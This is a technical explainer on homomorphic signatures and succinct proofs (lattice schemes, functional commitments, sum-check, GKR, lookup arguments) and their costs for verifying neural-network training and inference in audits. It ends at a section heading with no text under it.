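Hondelink implemented eleven pairing-based linear schemes on the same elliptic curve to compare them fairly. For devices with little computing power, he recommended a 2020 scheme by Li and colleagues, which has a small signing key and signs quickly. He also found that homomorphic signatures, unlike ordinary ones, had no standards.

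### Linear schemes that resist quantum computers

Anyone with a large quantum computer could recover α from *h* and *u* and then sign anything. This is the main reason for building linear schemes on lattices, regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. *Linearly Homomorphic Signature with Tight Security on Lattice* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces this line of work to a 2011 scheme by Boneh and Freeman.

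In the linear scheme that Boneh and Freeman present as a warm-up to their polynomial one, the public key includes a matrix A, a small prime *p* and a larger prime *q*. A signature on *m* is a vector σ of fairly small whole numbers that meets two conditions:

- σ mod p = m
- A · σ mod q = a hash of the label and the function

The operator combines signatures by taking the weighted sum of the vectors. With *p* = 97, the same entry might be 101 in the signature on 4 and 104 in the signature on 7. Then 2 × 101 + 3 × 104 = 514, which leaves remainder 29 when divided by 97. The entries tend to grow as the operator combines more signatures, and the verifier rejects vectors that are too long, so the scheme limits the number of inputs and the size of the weights.

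An operator that forged a signature on a wrong result would have two short vectors that meet the second condition for the same function. Their difference would be a short non-zero vector *x* with A · *x* = 0 modulo *q*. Finding such a vector is the short integer solution problem, which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. Lattice schemes also work on single bits (*p* = 2), whereas pairing-based schemes need a large prime.

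### Where a neural network stops being linear

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A linear scheme can certify these sums if the weights are public and a test author has signed the inputs. If the weights are instead secret and signed by the developer, the scheme fails because it cannot certify even one product of two signed values.

If the weights are public, a linearly homomorphic signature can certify a layer's weighted sums, but not the activation function that most layers apply next. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear function gives the same result whether it is applied before or after adding, but with 5 and −5, ReLU gives 5 if applied before adding and 0 if applied after. A network without activation functions would be linear, but any number of layers would then reduce to a single weighted sum.

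Language models also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input when computing how strongly each token should affect the others. They then apply softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive fractions that add up to 1. Scores of 0 and 0.69 become about 1/3 and 2/3. Doubling the scores gives about 1/5 and 4/5, whereas a linear function would double the fractions.

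In training, a linear scheme could certify the average of signed gradients from several machines, and a simple update that subtracts a fixed multiple of that average from signed weights. It could not certify how each machine computed its gradient, or an update by Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The signer could sign the result of each of these steps, but it would first have to check the step itself, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

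Certifying nonlinear steps with signatures alone requires a scheme that supports polynomials or general circuits, but Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues (2024) describe only the linear constructions as very efficient.

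## Homomorphic signatures beyond linear functions, and their remaining limits

Homomorphic signatures can handle nonlinear functions, although they are often described as limited to linear ones. The algebraic schemes did have this limit until 2011, when Boneh and Freeman published the first one for polynomials. In 2015 Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs published a scheme for arbitrary circuits up to a depth fixed in advance, and later schemes removed the bound on depth. Boneh and Freeman also acknowledge an older method that works for any function *f*. The data owner signs a dataset in the ordinary way, and the operator uses Micali's succinct proofs from 1994 to show that it knows a dataset with a valid signature on which *f* gives *y*. Since nonlinear functions were always possible this way, the important question for an auditor is how many resources they require.

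### Multiplying signatures

In the lattice scheme from the previous section, a signature on *m* is a vector of fairly small integers that leave remainder *m* when divided by a prime *p*. Vectors can be added but have no suitable product, so Boneh and Freeman replaced them with polynomials with integer coefficients, which anyone can multiply as well as add. A signature must still meet two conditions, one tied to the message and the other to the label and the function, and multiplying signatures preserves both.

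Whole numbers can illustrate the first condition. The earlier example, with *p* = 97, used the entries 101 and 104 for the readings 4 and 7. The product of the entries is 10,504, which leaves remainder 28 when divided by 97. This remainder equals 4 × 7, the product of the readings, which a linear scheme could not certify.

However, 10,504 has almost twice as many digits as 101 or 104. A polynomial of degree *d* needs signatures with roughly *d* times as many digits. The verifier has to reject signatures that are too long, so the scheme fixes a maximum degree when the signer creates the keys. For a constant degree, signature length grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

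Degree two is enough for a variance. For *k* readings the operator evaluates

- v = (k·m₁ − S)² + … + (k·m_k − S)², where S is the sum of the readings

For 4 and 7 this gives (8 − 11)² + (14 − 11)² = 18. Anyone can then divide 18 by k³ = 8 to get the true variance, 2.25.

Privacy is weaker than in the linear schemes. A signature splits into two factors in fewer ways than a message does, so a signature on a product leaks some information about the signatures used to produce it. Boneh and Freeman could not show that their polynomial scheme hides the data, and they left the problem open. They also had to assume that a hash function is perfectly random. *Homomorphic Signatures with Efficient Verification for Polynomial Functions* later avoided this assumption.

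A bound on polynomial degree limits a homomorphic signature scheme to shallow neural networks. Even if a designer replaced every ReLU with squaring, each layer would double the degree, so ten layers would give degree 1,024 and a hundred would give 2¹⁰⁰.

### The 2015 scheme for circuits

Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs sign data one bit at a time. The public key contains a wide matrix A, a fixed matrix G, and a random-looking matrix Vᵢ for each position *i* in the dataset, all with entries modulo a large number *q*. A signature on the bit *x* in position *i* is a matrix U with small entries such that

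- A·U + x·G = Vᵢ

The signer generated A together with a trapdoor, secret information that lets the signer find a small U for any right-hand side. Without the trapdoor, finding such a U is about as hard as the short integer solution problem.

G contains powers of two. With *q* = 97 and a single row, it would be (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64). It is used to write numbers in binary. For example, G⁻¹(13) is the column (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), because 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. For a matrix V, G⁻¹(V) is the matrix of binary digits of V's entries, so G·G⁻¹(V) = V. The entries of G⁻¹(V) are only zeros and ones, however large those of V are.

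Adding two signature equations gives a signature on the sum:

- A·(U₁ + U₂) + (x₁ + x₂)·G = V₁ + V₂

For the product, multiply the first signature's equation on the right by G⁻¹(V₂):

- V₁·G⁻¹(V₂) = A·U₁·G⁻¹(V₂) + x₁·G·G⁻¹(V₂)

The last part, G·G⁻¹(V₂), is just V₂, which equals A·U₂ + x₂·G. Substituting this and collecting the terms that contain A gives

- V₁·G⁻¹(V₂) = A·(U₁·G⁻¹(V₂) + x₁·U₂) + x₁x₂·G

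This has the same form as the original equation, with x₁x₂ as the signed value. The signature on the product is therefore

- U′ = U₁·G⁻¹(V₂) + x₁·U₂

and the matrix to check it against is V′ = V₁·G⁻¹(V₂). The operator needs x₁ to compute U′, which is no problem because it holds the data. The verifier needs neither the data nor the original signatures. It works through *f* gate by gate on the public matrices, arrives at a matrix V_f, and accepts the result *y* if U has small entries and A·U + y·G = V_f. Addition and multiplication of bits are enough to build any circuit.

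Suppose a forger produces a small U* for the wrong bit y*, when an honest operator would have got U and *y*. Both satisfy the equation for V_f, and subtracting one from the other gives

- A·(U − U*) = (y* − y)·G

The two bits differ, so the right-hand side is G or −G, and the forger has found a small matrix that turns A into G. Equations in G are easy to solve with small numbers by writing the target in binary, and the small matrix converts those solutions into small solutions for A. A successful forger could therefore solve the short integer solution problem.

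The basic proof covers only attackers that choose their data before seeing the public key. *Implementation and Performance Analysis of Homomorphic Signature Schemes* (Carnemolla, Catalano et al.) reports that the 2015 paper also gives a conversion that removes this restriction.

### Why the depth runs out

The entries of U grow with every gate. Suppose that those of U₁ and U₂ are at most β in size and that the matrices have *m* columns. Each entry of U₁·G⁻¹(V₂) adds up as many as *m* entries of U₁, so it can reach mβ, and x₁·U₂ can add another β. After *d* levels of multiplication the bound is

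- (m + 1)ᵈ · β

The verifier must limit the size of the entries, because large solutions are easy to find. The bound must stay below *q*, so *q* needs more than d · log₂(m + 1) bits. If *m* is 10,000, each level adds about 13.3 bits, so ten levels need about 133 bits and a thousand need about 13,300. The signer must choose *q* when it creates the keys, which fixes the maximum depth and makes this a leveled scheme.

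The two factors contribute differently to the growth, because U₂ is multiplied only by x₁, which is 0 or 1. An operator multiplying a long chain of freshly signed bits can therefore make the running product the second factor each time, so that each new bit adds at most *m*β to the bound instead of multiplying it by *m* + 1. This doesn't help much with training, where both factors of a typical product are results of earlier computation.

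Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, once had the same problem. Its ciphertexts contain noise that grows with every operation. In 2009, Craig Gentry solved this with a technique called bootstrapping. The idea is to publish an encryption of the decryption key, which the server uses to run the decryption algorithm on the noisy ciphertext while everything stays encrypted. The output is a new encryption of the same message whose noise depends only on the short decryption computation.

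Gay and Ursu's *On Instantiating Unleveled Fully-Homomorphic Signatures from Falsifiable Assumptions* explains that signatures have no equivalent. A ciphertext determines its message, but Vᵢ does not determine the signed bit, because a small U exists for 0 and another for 1. The scheme needs this property because the signer publishes Vᵢ before it knows which bit it will sign. Vᵢ therefore contains no message for a decryption algorithm to recover. The holder of the signing key could replace a large U by signing the intermediate result afresh, but would first have to verify that result.

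Gay and Ursu remove the depth limit with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. Their public key contains an encryption of zero for each position in the dataset. A signature on *m* in position *i* is a zero-knowledge proof of the false statement that the *i*-th ciphertext encrypts *m*. The signer can produce this proof because it holds a trapdoor to the proof system. An obfuscated public program also contains trapdoors. Given two signed bits, it checks both proofs, applies one gate to the two ciphertexts and issues a new proof for the result. Because each gate produces a new proof, there is no matrix that grows with each gate and could become too large.

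Researchers disagree about whether this scheme rests on acceptable assumptions. Gay and Ursu say that all their building blocks can come from falsifiable assumptions, but they concede in a footnote that obfuscation is not itself formally a falsifiable assumption, because a referee cannot efficiently check that two programs compute the same function. Afshar, Cheng and Goyal, in *Leveled Fully-Homomorphic Signatures from Batch Arguments*, count this against the scheme and add that existing obfuscators need either non-standard assumptions or a careful combination of several assumptions. The scheme is also far from practical use, and Gay and Ursu themselves call it a feasibility result.

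### Other routes to general functions

Functional commitments offer a way past a fixed depth without obfuscation. They let someone commit to a list of values and later give a short proof of what a function *f* outputs on that list. Catalano, Fiore and Tucker used one to build a homomorphic signature in 2022. For each value, the signer commits to a list with that value in its proper position and zeros everywhere else, then signs the commitment with a linearly homomorphic scheme. The operator adds these commitments to get a commitment to the full list, uses the linear signatures to show that it is genuine, and proves the output of *f* on that list. The linear scheme only has to authenticate the data because the functional commitment handles the nonlinear computation.

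Their scheme covers polynomials of constant degree. A 2023 scheme by Balbás, Catalano, Fiore and Lai covers circuits of any depth, up to a maximum width fixed at the start, but it relies on a newer assumption.

Afshar and colleagues build on batch arguments, which are short proofs that every statement in a long list is true. In the approach they start from, the operator rewrites *f* without NOT gates by supplying each data bit and its opposite as inputs. An ordinary signature on a bit is evidence for one of its two input wires. The proof shows that the operator holds valid signatures for a set of input wires that makes the rewritten circuit accept *y*. The resulting signature grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, whatever its depth, and its security follows from standard assumptions. However, nobody can compute further on the result. Afshar and colleagues also give a version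 that allows further computation, but its signatures grow with both the depth and the number of successive evaluations.

Micali's route, which puts an ordinary signature inside a succinct proof, is the most flexible, but its security is hard to prove because the argument relies on a knowledge assumption. The cheating operator can request signatures from the signer while preparing its proof, but the program that is supposed to extract the witness lacks the signing key needed to answer those requests. Anthoine, Balbás and Fiore note in *Fully-Succinct Multi-Key Homomorphic Signatures from Standard Assumptions* that security in this setting is a stronger requirement, and that there are some impossibility results for it.

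### What the implementations cost

Carnemolla and colleagues implemented three of these schemes in Rust and timed them computing the variance of 20 numbers on a single thread.

| | Lattice scheme, 2015 | Functional commitment, 2022 | Functional commitment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Circuits of bounded depth | Polynomials of constant degree | Circuits of bounded width |
| Generating keys | 2.4 hours | 0.5 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
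| Signing | 52.5 hours | 0.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Evaluating | 18.7 seconds | 44.1 seconds | 7.8 minutes |
| Verifying | 6.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Proof size | 3.9 MB | 2.1 kB | 1.7 kB |
| Security level | 30 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |

A laptop can break a scheme with thirty-bit security in seconds, because the attack takes only about a billion operations. Carnemolla and colleagues call this level almost meaningless and chose it only because the experiment would not otherwise have finished, so the lattice column understates the resources a usable version would need. Shaar's 2018 paper, *Packed leveled fully homomorphic signatures from ideal lattices*, implements a variant with shorter signatures and smaller keys that signs many items with one signature. It can add and multiply packed items position by position, but it cannot move an item to another position, which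 arbitrary computation would require.

All three schemes take between several seconds and several minutes to evaluate the variance of 20 numbers, which a pocket calculator gives at once.

### Linear signatures joined to a succinct proof

The best measured results for large datasets come from Fiore and Tucker (2022), in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Signed Data with Applications to Verifiable Computation*. They combine a linearly homomorphic signature with a SNARK and call the construction a homomorphic signature for NP. The function may take a hidden, unsigned input *w* as well as the signed data *x*. The resulting signature certifies that y = f(x, w) for some *w* that the operator knows.

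The obvious way to combine the two is to have the SNARK check every signature along with the computation. A SNARK's workload is measured in constraints, the equations that a valid transcript must satisfy. Checking one signature takes at least 5,000 constraints, while computing a variance over *t* values takes only 2t + 2. For a million values, that is about two million constraints for the variance and at least five billion for the signatures.

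Fiore and Tucker move signature verification out of the SNARK. The operator commits to the data as a polynomial, and the SNARK proves that *f* gives *y* on the committed data. The operator must also show that the committed data are the signed data. A random challenge *r*, chosen after the commitment, reduces this to checking one weighted sum. For example, the readings 4 and 7 become the polynomial 4 + 7r, again modulo 97, which has the value 74 at *r* = 10. The operator proves that the committed polynomial has this value at 10, and the linear signature certifies that the signed readings, with weights 1 and 10, add up to the same number. If the operator had committed to 4 and 8 instead, the polynomial would give 84. In a field of realistic size, two different datasets almost never give the same value at a random point. The operator hides the value in a commitment, so the auditor does not learn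 even this sum.

For statistics over recent values in a data stream, Fiore and Tucker's system, SPHinx, generated proofs 15 to 1,300 times faster than solutions that put everything into the Marlin SNARK. Its weakness was verification, because the verifier had to hash the label of every input and combine the results, as in the 2009 linear scheme.

*Verification-efficient Homomorphic Signatures for Verifiable Computation over Data Streams* (Anthoine, Cozzo and Fiore, 2025) removed most of that work by replacing the hashed labels with powers of a secret number. The operator can combine these powers and give the verifier a short proof that it did so correctly. The verifier's remaining work is ordinary field arithmetic, which is much faster. For a variance over 2²⁰ (about a million) inputs, verification time fell from 21.1 seconds to 0.24 seconds. Proving became about 7% slower, and signing became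 about three times slower, at 1.7 milliseconds per value. The inputs must also be consecutive or nearly consecutive items in the stream.

The 2025 paper claims to beat the SNARK-only solution "on all fronts", but its own figures do not support this for verification, which takes about 11 milliseconds with the SNARK-only solution. The proving-time comparison is partly simulated, because the experiment added 5,000 constraints per input to the SNARK-only prover instead of having it check real signatures. That number is probably too low, which would make the true proving-time advantage of the paper's scheme larger than reported.

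These savings depend on *f* being simple. For model training, the SNARK would have to prove the training computation either way. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, so 5,000 constraints for checking a signature on each token would add almost nothing.

### What remains of the linear restriction

Some homomorphic signature schemes support more than linear functions, but those that run efficiently on large datasets without an additional proof system are limited to linear ones. Low-degree polynomials are practical on small datasets. For general circuits, the options are feasibility results and schemes that rely on a succinct proof, or something close to one, and use the signature to tie the proof to authenticated data. Chakraborty sees the whole field shifting from algebraic constructions to proof-based ones.

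The restriction is tighter when the data come from several signers. *Beyond Linear* (Davoodi and Jamal, 2026), a master's thesis, reports that all earlier implemented multi-key schemes were linear. The thesis adds quadratic functions of bounded rank, which are sums of a few products, each multiplying two weighted sums of the data. A variance requires the sum of the squares of all the readings, which has too high a rank, so the thesis handles squares with a separate extension.

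### A training run as a circuit

Take a run of a million steps on a model with 100 layers. Each step goes forward and then backward through all the layers, and the next step cannot start without the updated weights. The longest chain of dependent operations therefore passes through

- 10⁶ steps × 100 layers × 2 directions = 2 × 10⁸ layers

A layer is itself many gates deep. Adding 16,384 products in pairs takes 14 successive rounds of addition, and a layer of a language model contains several such sums in sequence, plus a softmax. If each layer is 100 operations deep, which is a guess, the total depth is about 2 × 10¹⁰. Schemes that work on single bits would need an even deeper circuit, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes several gates in sequence.

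With *m* = 10,000 and only one multiplication per layer, the worst-case bound for the 2015 scheme requires a *q* of about 2.7 billion bits. A single matrix entry would take about 330 megabytes. *m* would also have to be far larger than 10,000, because G needs at least one column for every bit of *q*.

Schemes for unbounded depth avoid that problem but can have others. In the pairing-based version that Anthoine, Balbás and Fiore describe, signature size grows with the square of the depth, and the public parameters grow with the fifth power of the width. A circuit 10,000 gates wide would need parameters on the order of 10²⁰ elements. In theory, the batch-argument scheme for a single evaluation scales best. Its signature size depends on the logarithm of the circuit's size, which is about 86 for 10²⁶ gates, so even a whole training run would have a short signature.

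Verification time is the harder obstacle. In the 2015 scheme and in Gay and Ursu's, the verifier repeats *f* gate by gate on matrices or ciphertexts. In Afshar and colleagues' scheme, the verifier must at least read the circuit. For a training run written as a circuit, either task would take about as much work as the training itself, and far more where each gate becomes a matrix operation.

Many schemes let the verifier process *f* once, keep a short digest of it, and then check each result in a time that does not depend on the size of *f*. This saves work when the same *f* runs on many datasets. An evaluation could meet that condition if the weights and the question count as data, because *f* then consists of the architecture and the marking program, which are the same for every question. A large training run happens only once, so a digest of the whole run would not be reused. An auditor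 could instead treat a single training step as *f* and reuse its digest a million times, but then each step must compute on the signed output of the step before. The scheme by Afshar and colleagues allows this, but its signature grows with the number of steps.

### Who would sign the data

If the trainer holds the signing key, it can sign anything, so a signature gives the auditor no more assurance than a commitment would. An auditor could inspect the training data and sign them, but the trainer usually wants to keep the data from the auditor. Most web pages carry no signature that a homomorphic scheme could use. The plausible outside signers are tamper-resistant measuring devices, the author of a test, and companies that license data to the trainer.

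With several signers, the operator needs a multi-key scheme. Fiore, Mitrokotsa and colleagues introduced the idea in *Multi-key homomorphic authenticators* and gave a lattice construction for circuits of bounded depth. Its signatures grow at least in proportion to the number of signers, which would be a problem for a dataset with a million contributors.

Anthoine, Balbás and Fiore remove this growth by combining a functional commitment with a batch argument. The operator builds the commitment one value at a time and uses the batch argument to prove that each step changed exactly one position and that the right person signed the value inserted there. The operator then uses the functional commitment to prove the result of *f*. The signature's size still grows with the depth of *f*, but not with the number of signers.

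Their security guarantee does not cover results that involve data signed with a compromised key. This matters for AI audits in which the test author signs the questions and the developer signs the weights. The developer is also the operator, so the party with a reason to cheat holds one of the keys. The auditor wants to know that the declared answer follows from the signed question and at least some set of weights, even if the developer signed those weights dishonestly. A 2018 scheme by Lai and colleagues guarantees this using SNARKs. They also proved that any multi-key scheme with this guarantee yields a succinct argument for general statements, so such schemes need non-falsifiable assumptions. An auditor who accepts those assumptions can use a succinct proof directly, with the weights as a hidden witness and no signature from the developer.

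## Checking neural-network arithmetic with random challenges

Most of the arithmetic in neural-network inference and training is matrix multiplication, so that is mostly what a succinct proof about a network has to cover. A verifier can check a matrix product with much less work than computing it, because a single random test can replace recomputing every entry.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose a prover multiplies A by B and claims that the product is C, where each inner bracket is a row:

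- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for this in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br), which must be equal if C = AB. With r = (2, 3) and arithmetic modulo 101:

- Br = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236), which is (3, 34) modulo 101
- Cr = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236), which is also (3, 34)

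The verifier accepts. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last entry of Cr would have been 239, or 37 modulo 101. The verifier would have rejected C, but without learning which entry was wrong.

An error of 1 in the last entry of C changes the last entry of Cr by r₂, so the verifier misses it only if r₂ = 0, which has probability 1/101. Adding more errors does not help the prover. If a row has several errors, pick one and fix every entry of r except the one that multiplies it. Only one of the 101 possible values for that entry makes the errors cancel. In a field with 2 × 10¹⁸ elements, the probability of missing an error is below 10⁻¹⁸.

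The verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew that r would be (2, 3) could raise 43 by 3 and lower 50 by 2, and the errors would cancel because 3·2 − 2·3 = 0.

The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n² because it computes three matrix-vector products of n² multiplications each. For n = 16,384, the check takes about 805 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion, or about 5,500 times fewer.

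However, the verifier needs all three matrices for this check. In an audit, A might hold secret weights. The prover would also have to send at least one intermediate matrix for each layer of a deep network. The methods below let the verifier check a product without receiving it.

### Turning a table into a polynomial

A multilinear extension is a polynomial that matches a table of numbers at the table's own positions and also has a value everywhere else. If the rows and columns of A are numbered 0 and 1, its multilinear extension is

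- Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

At row 1, column 1, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as it should. "Multilinear" means that no variable appears with a power above one. Every table with 2ᵛ entries has exactly one multilinear extension in v variables, one for each bit of an entry's position. For a table f with four entries, it is

- f̃(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·f(0,0) + (1−x)y·f(0,1) + x(1−y)·f(1,0) + xy·f(1,1)

The same formula gives B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. The false matrix, with 51 in place of 50, has the extension C̃(x, y) + xy. The two matrices differ in only one of four entries, but their extensions differ wherever x and y are both nonzero, which is 10,000 of the 10,201 points modulo 101. At (2, 3), the true extension equals 100 and the false one equals 106, which is 5 modulo 101.

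Two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. The multilinear extension of a million values has 20 variables and a total degree of at most 20, whereas a polynomial in one variable needs a degree of just under a million to fit the same values.

The value at one random point can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the whole table. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) points out that this fingerprint is weaker than a cryptographic hash, because it is reliable only if the prover fixes the table before learning the point.

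### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990, lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. A neuron's weighted sum has this form. Take the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and the inputs 5, 6, 7, 8, whose multilinear extensions are the same as those of A and B. Their product is

- g(x, y) = (1 + 2x + y)(5 + 2x + y)

and its sum over the four positions is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. The protocol runs as follows, again modulo 101:

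1. The prover claims that the sum is 70.
2. The prover adds up g over the two values of y, leaves x open, and sends g₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 17 + 28X + 8X².
3. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then sends the random challenge 3 and computes g₁(3) = 173 = 72. The prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 72.
4. The prover sends g₂(Y) = g(3, Y) = 77 + 18Y + Y².
5. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173 = 72. It picks the random challenge 10 and computes g₂(10) = 357 = 54.
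6. The verifier computes g(3, 10) = 17 × 21 = 357 = 54 for itself, finds the same value and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims 71. The correct g₁ would fail the check in step 3, so the prover sends something else, such as 17 + 29X + 8X². This passes, but at the challenge 3 it gives 75 instead of 72, so the prover must defend another false claim. In step 4 the prover can send 77 + 21Y + Y², which also passes. At the challenge 10 that polynomial gives 84, but the verifier calculates 54 itself and rejects.

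A cheating prover avoids detection only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at a challenge. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the probability is at most 2/101 in each round. For n variables, each of degree at most μ, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) bounds the total error by μn divided by the size of the field. With 20 variables, degree 2 and a field of 2 × 10¹⁸ elements, the bound is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

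In that case the sum has about a million terms, but the prover sends only n(μ + 1) = 60 numbers. The prover's work is proportional to the number of terms, because each challenge halves the size of its tables. For example, the challenge 3 reduces the four weights 1, 2, 3, 4 to 7 and 8, the extension's values at (3, 0) and (3, 1).

In step 6 the verifier needs the extensions of the weights and the inputs at just one point, where the weights' extension is 17 and the inputs' is 21. If the weights are secret, the prover can supply the 17 and prove that it matches the committed weights. The prover can also derive the challenges by hashing its own messages, which removes the interaction.

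### Matrix products without the matrices

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, applied sum-check directly to matrix multiplication. Each entry of a product is a sum over the columns of A and the rows of B, and the multilinear extensions obey the same rule. For 2 × 2 matrices this is

- C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y)

The verifier picks the point (2, 3), and the prover claims that C̃(2, 3) = 100. The right-hand side is a sum over one variable, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, so it needs one round. The prover sends (5 + Z)(8 + 2Z) = 40 + 18Z + 2Z². The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 40 and 60, add up to 100, and picks 7 as the challenge. It then only has to confirm that Ã(2, 7) = 12 and B̃(7, 3) = 22, whose product matches the prover's polynomial at 7.

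For n × n matrices, the protocol takes log₂ n rounds. With n = 16,384, the prover sends 14 quadratics, or 42 numbers, in place of the 268 million entries of C. If multiplying the matrices takes time T(n) by the prover's chosen method, Thaler's prover takes T(n) + O(n²) in total, so the extra work becomes a smaller share as the matrices grow. This assumes that the original multiplication and the proof use the same kind of arithmetic. On AI chips, which are built for low-precision numbers, each finite-field operation takes much longer than an ordinary one.

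### From the output back to the input

Suppose A holds the weights of one layer and B holds the outputs of the layer before it. The prover can open its commitment to show that Ã(2, 7) = 12. The equation B̃(7, 3) = 22 is then a claim about the previous layer, and the verifier can check it with another sum-check without seeing B. Repeating this moves the claim back one layer at a time until it is about the network's input, which the verifier has.

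Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed their protocol, usually called GKR, on this principle for arithmetic circuits. Let Vᵢ be the table of gate values in layer i, with the output as layer 0. Let addᵢ(z, a, b) be 1 if gate z in layer i adds the values of gates a and b in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise, and define multᵢ in the same way for multiplication. After replacing each table by its multilinear extension, every layer satisfies

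- Vᵢ(z) = sum over all a and b of addᵢ(z, a, b)·(Vᵢ₊₁(a) + Vᵢ₊₁(b)) + multᵢ(z, a, b)·Vᵢ₊₁(a)·Vᵢ₊₁(b)

A sum-check on this equation turns a claim about Vᵢ at one point into claims about Vᵢ₊₁ at two points. To keep the number of claims from doubling at every layer, the prover also sends the values of Vᵢ₊₁ along the line through the two points, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier picks a random point on the line and continues with the claim at that point. If the claimed output is false, the claims about earlier layers are almost certainly false too, and the verifier finds a mismatch when it computes the input's fingerprint itself.

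For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and depth d, Thaler gives the verifier's time as roughly n + d·log S, up to logarithmic factors. The main obstacle was originally the prover's running time, which in a naive implementation is proportional to at least S³. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S·log S, and Thaler's 2013 paper reduced it to a constant multiple of S for circuits with regular wiring. In his tests on matrix multiplication and on counting distinct items in a data stream, the prover ran at least 200 times faster than the previous implementation and less than ten times slower than a program that only evaluated the circuit.

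Thaler also gave a version for applying one computation to many separate inputs, such as running the same model on every test question in an evaluation. The verifier's preparation then depends on the size of one copy of the circuit, not on the number of inputs.

Designers of proofs for neural networks often use a dedicated protocol for each type of layer instead of proving each gate separately. Balbás and colleagues showed when such protocols can be combined. They rewrote convolution, the main operation in many image models, as a matrix product so that they could use Thaler's protocol to prove it. Their proofs were up to ten times shorter than the previous best, and proving was up to five times faster.

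The verifier saves time only if the computation is large enough. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports GKR proofs for a single block of a transformer, the architecture of most language models. Proving took 41 seconds and verification took 0.18 seconds, while rerunning the block took 0.09 seconds. A verifier that already held the weights could have checked the result faster by recomputing it.

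### Looking up what arithmetic cannot express

Sum-check works well on polynomials of low degree, but ReLU, softmax and a network's other nonlinear functions are not low-degree polynomials. Most systems handle these functions with a lookup argument, in which the parties agree on a table of all permitted input-output pairs and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover could instead split every number into bits and write each function as a circuit on those bits, but that takes many gates per value.

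Take a table for ReLU on the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2, with the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both parties turn each pair into the single number input + 10 × output. Modulo 101, the table becomes 100, 0, 11 and 22. In a widely used method called LogUp, the prover commits in advance to the pairs it used and to how often each table row occurs among them. Write a₁, a₂, … for the numbers that stand for the pairs used, t₁, t₂, … for the table and m₁, m₂, … for the counts. The verifier then picks another random number α, and the prover shows that

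- 1/(α − a₁) + 1/(α − a₂) + … = m₁/(α − t₁) + m₂/(α − t₂) + …

Suppose the network applied ReLU to 2, −1 and 2. The pairs used become 22, 100 and 22, and the counts are 1, 0, 0 and 2. With α = 24, both sides equal 98. If the prover had claimed that ReLU(−1) = 1, that pair would have become 9 and the left side 28. No choice of counts can produce the term 1/(α − 9) for every α, so a prover that has already committed to its counts will almost certainly fail. The prover can use a version of GKR to show that the two sums are equal.

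The equation holds only modulo the prime, so if the prover used the false pair exactly 101 times, the pair's contributions would sum to zero modulo 101 and the check would miss it. This is a danger for large models on small fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2 × 10⁹ but needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups to run 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B. It therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

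A table for a function of a 16-bit number has 65,536 rows, but a 32-bit number would need over four billion, so designers break functions into smaller parts:

- Softmax needs exponentials. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) rewrites them as powers of two. For example, e⁻³ is about 2^(−4.328), which is 2⁻⁴ × 2^(−0.328). The first factor is a division by 16, and the second comes from a table that only has to cover fractions between 0 and 1.
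- Normalisation rescales each token's list of values to a standard size. The prover can add up the squares by sum-check, look up one inverse square root and multiply every value by it.
- Rounding brings large sums back to the small integers that the next layer expects. To divide 70 by 16, the prover supplies the quotient 4 and the remainder 6. The verifier checks that 4 × 16 + 6 = 70, and a lookup shows that 6 lies between 0 and 15.

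The rounding step needs one more lookup, because the prover could also offer the quotient 10 and the remainder 11. These give 171, which equals 70 modulo 101. The lookup rules this out by limiting the quotient to between 0 and 5, which keeps the total below 101. Solberg puts such limits on every equation in his system, because a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, close to his prime of about 2³¹. These methods assume exact integers, although approximate versions of sum-check exist for floating-point numbers.

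### Why a small part of the network can take most of the proving time

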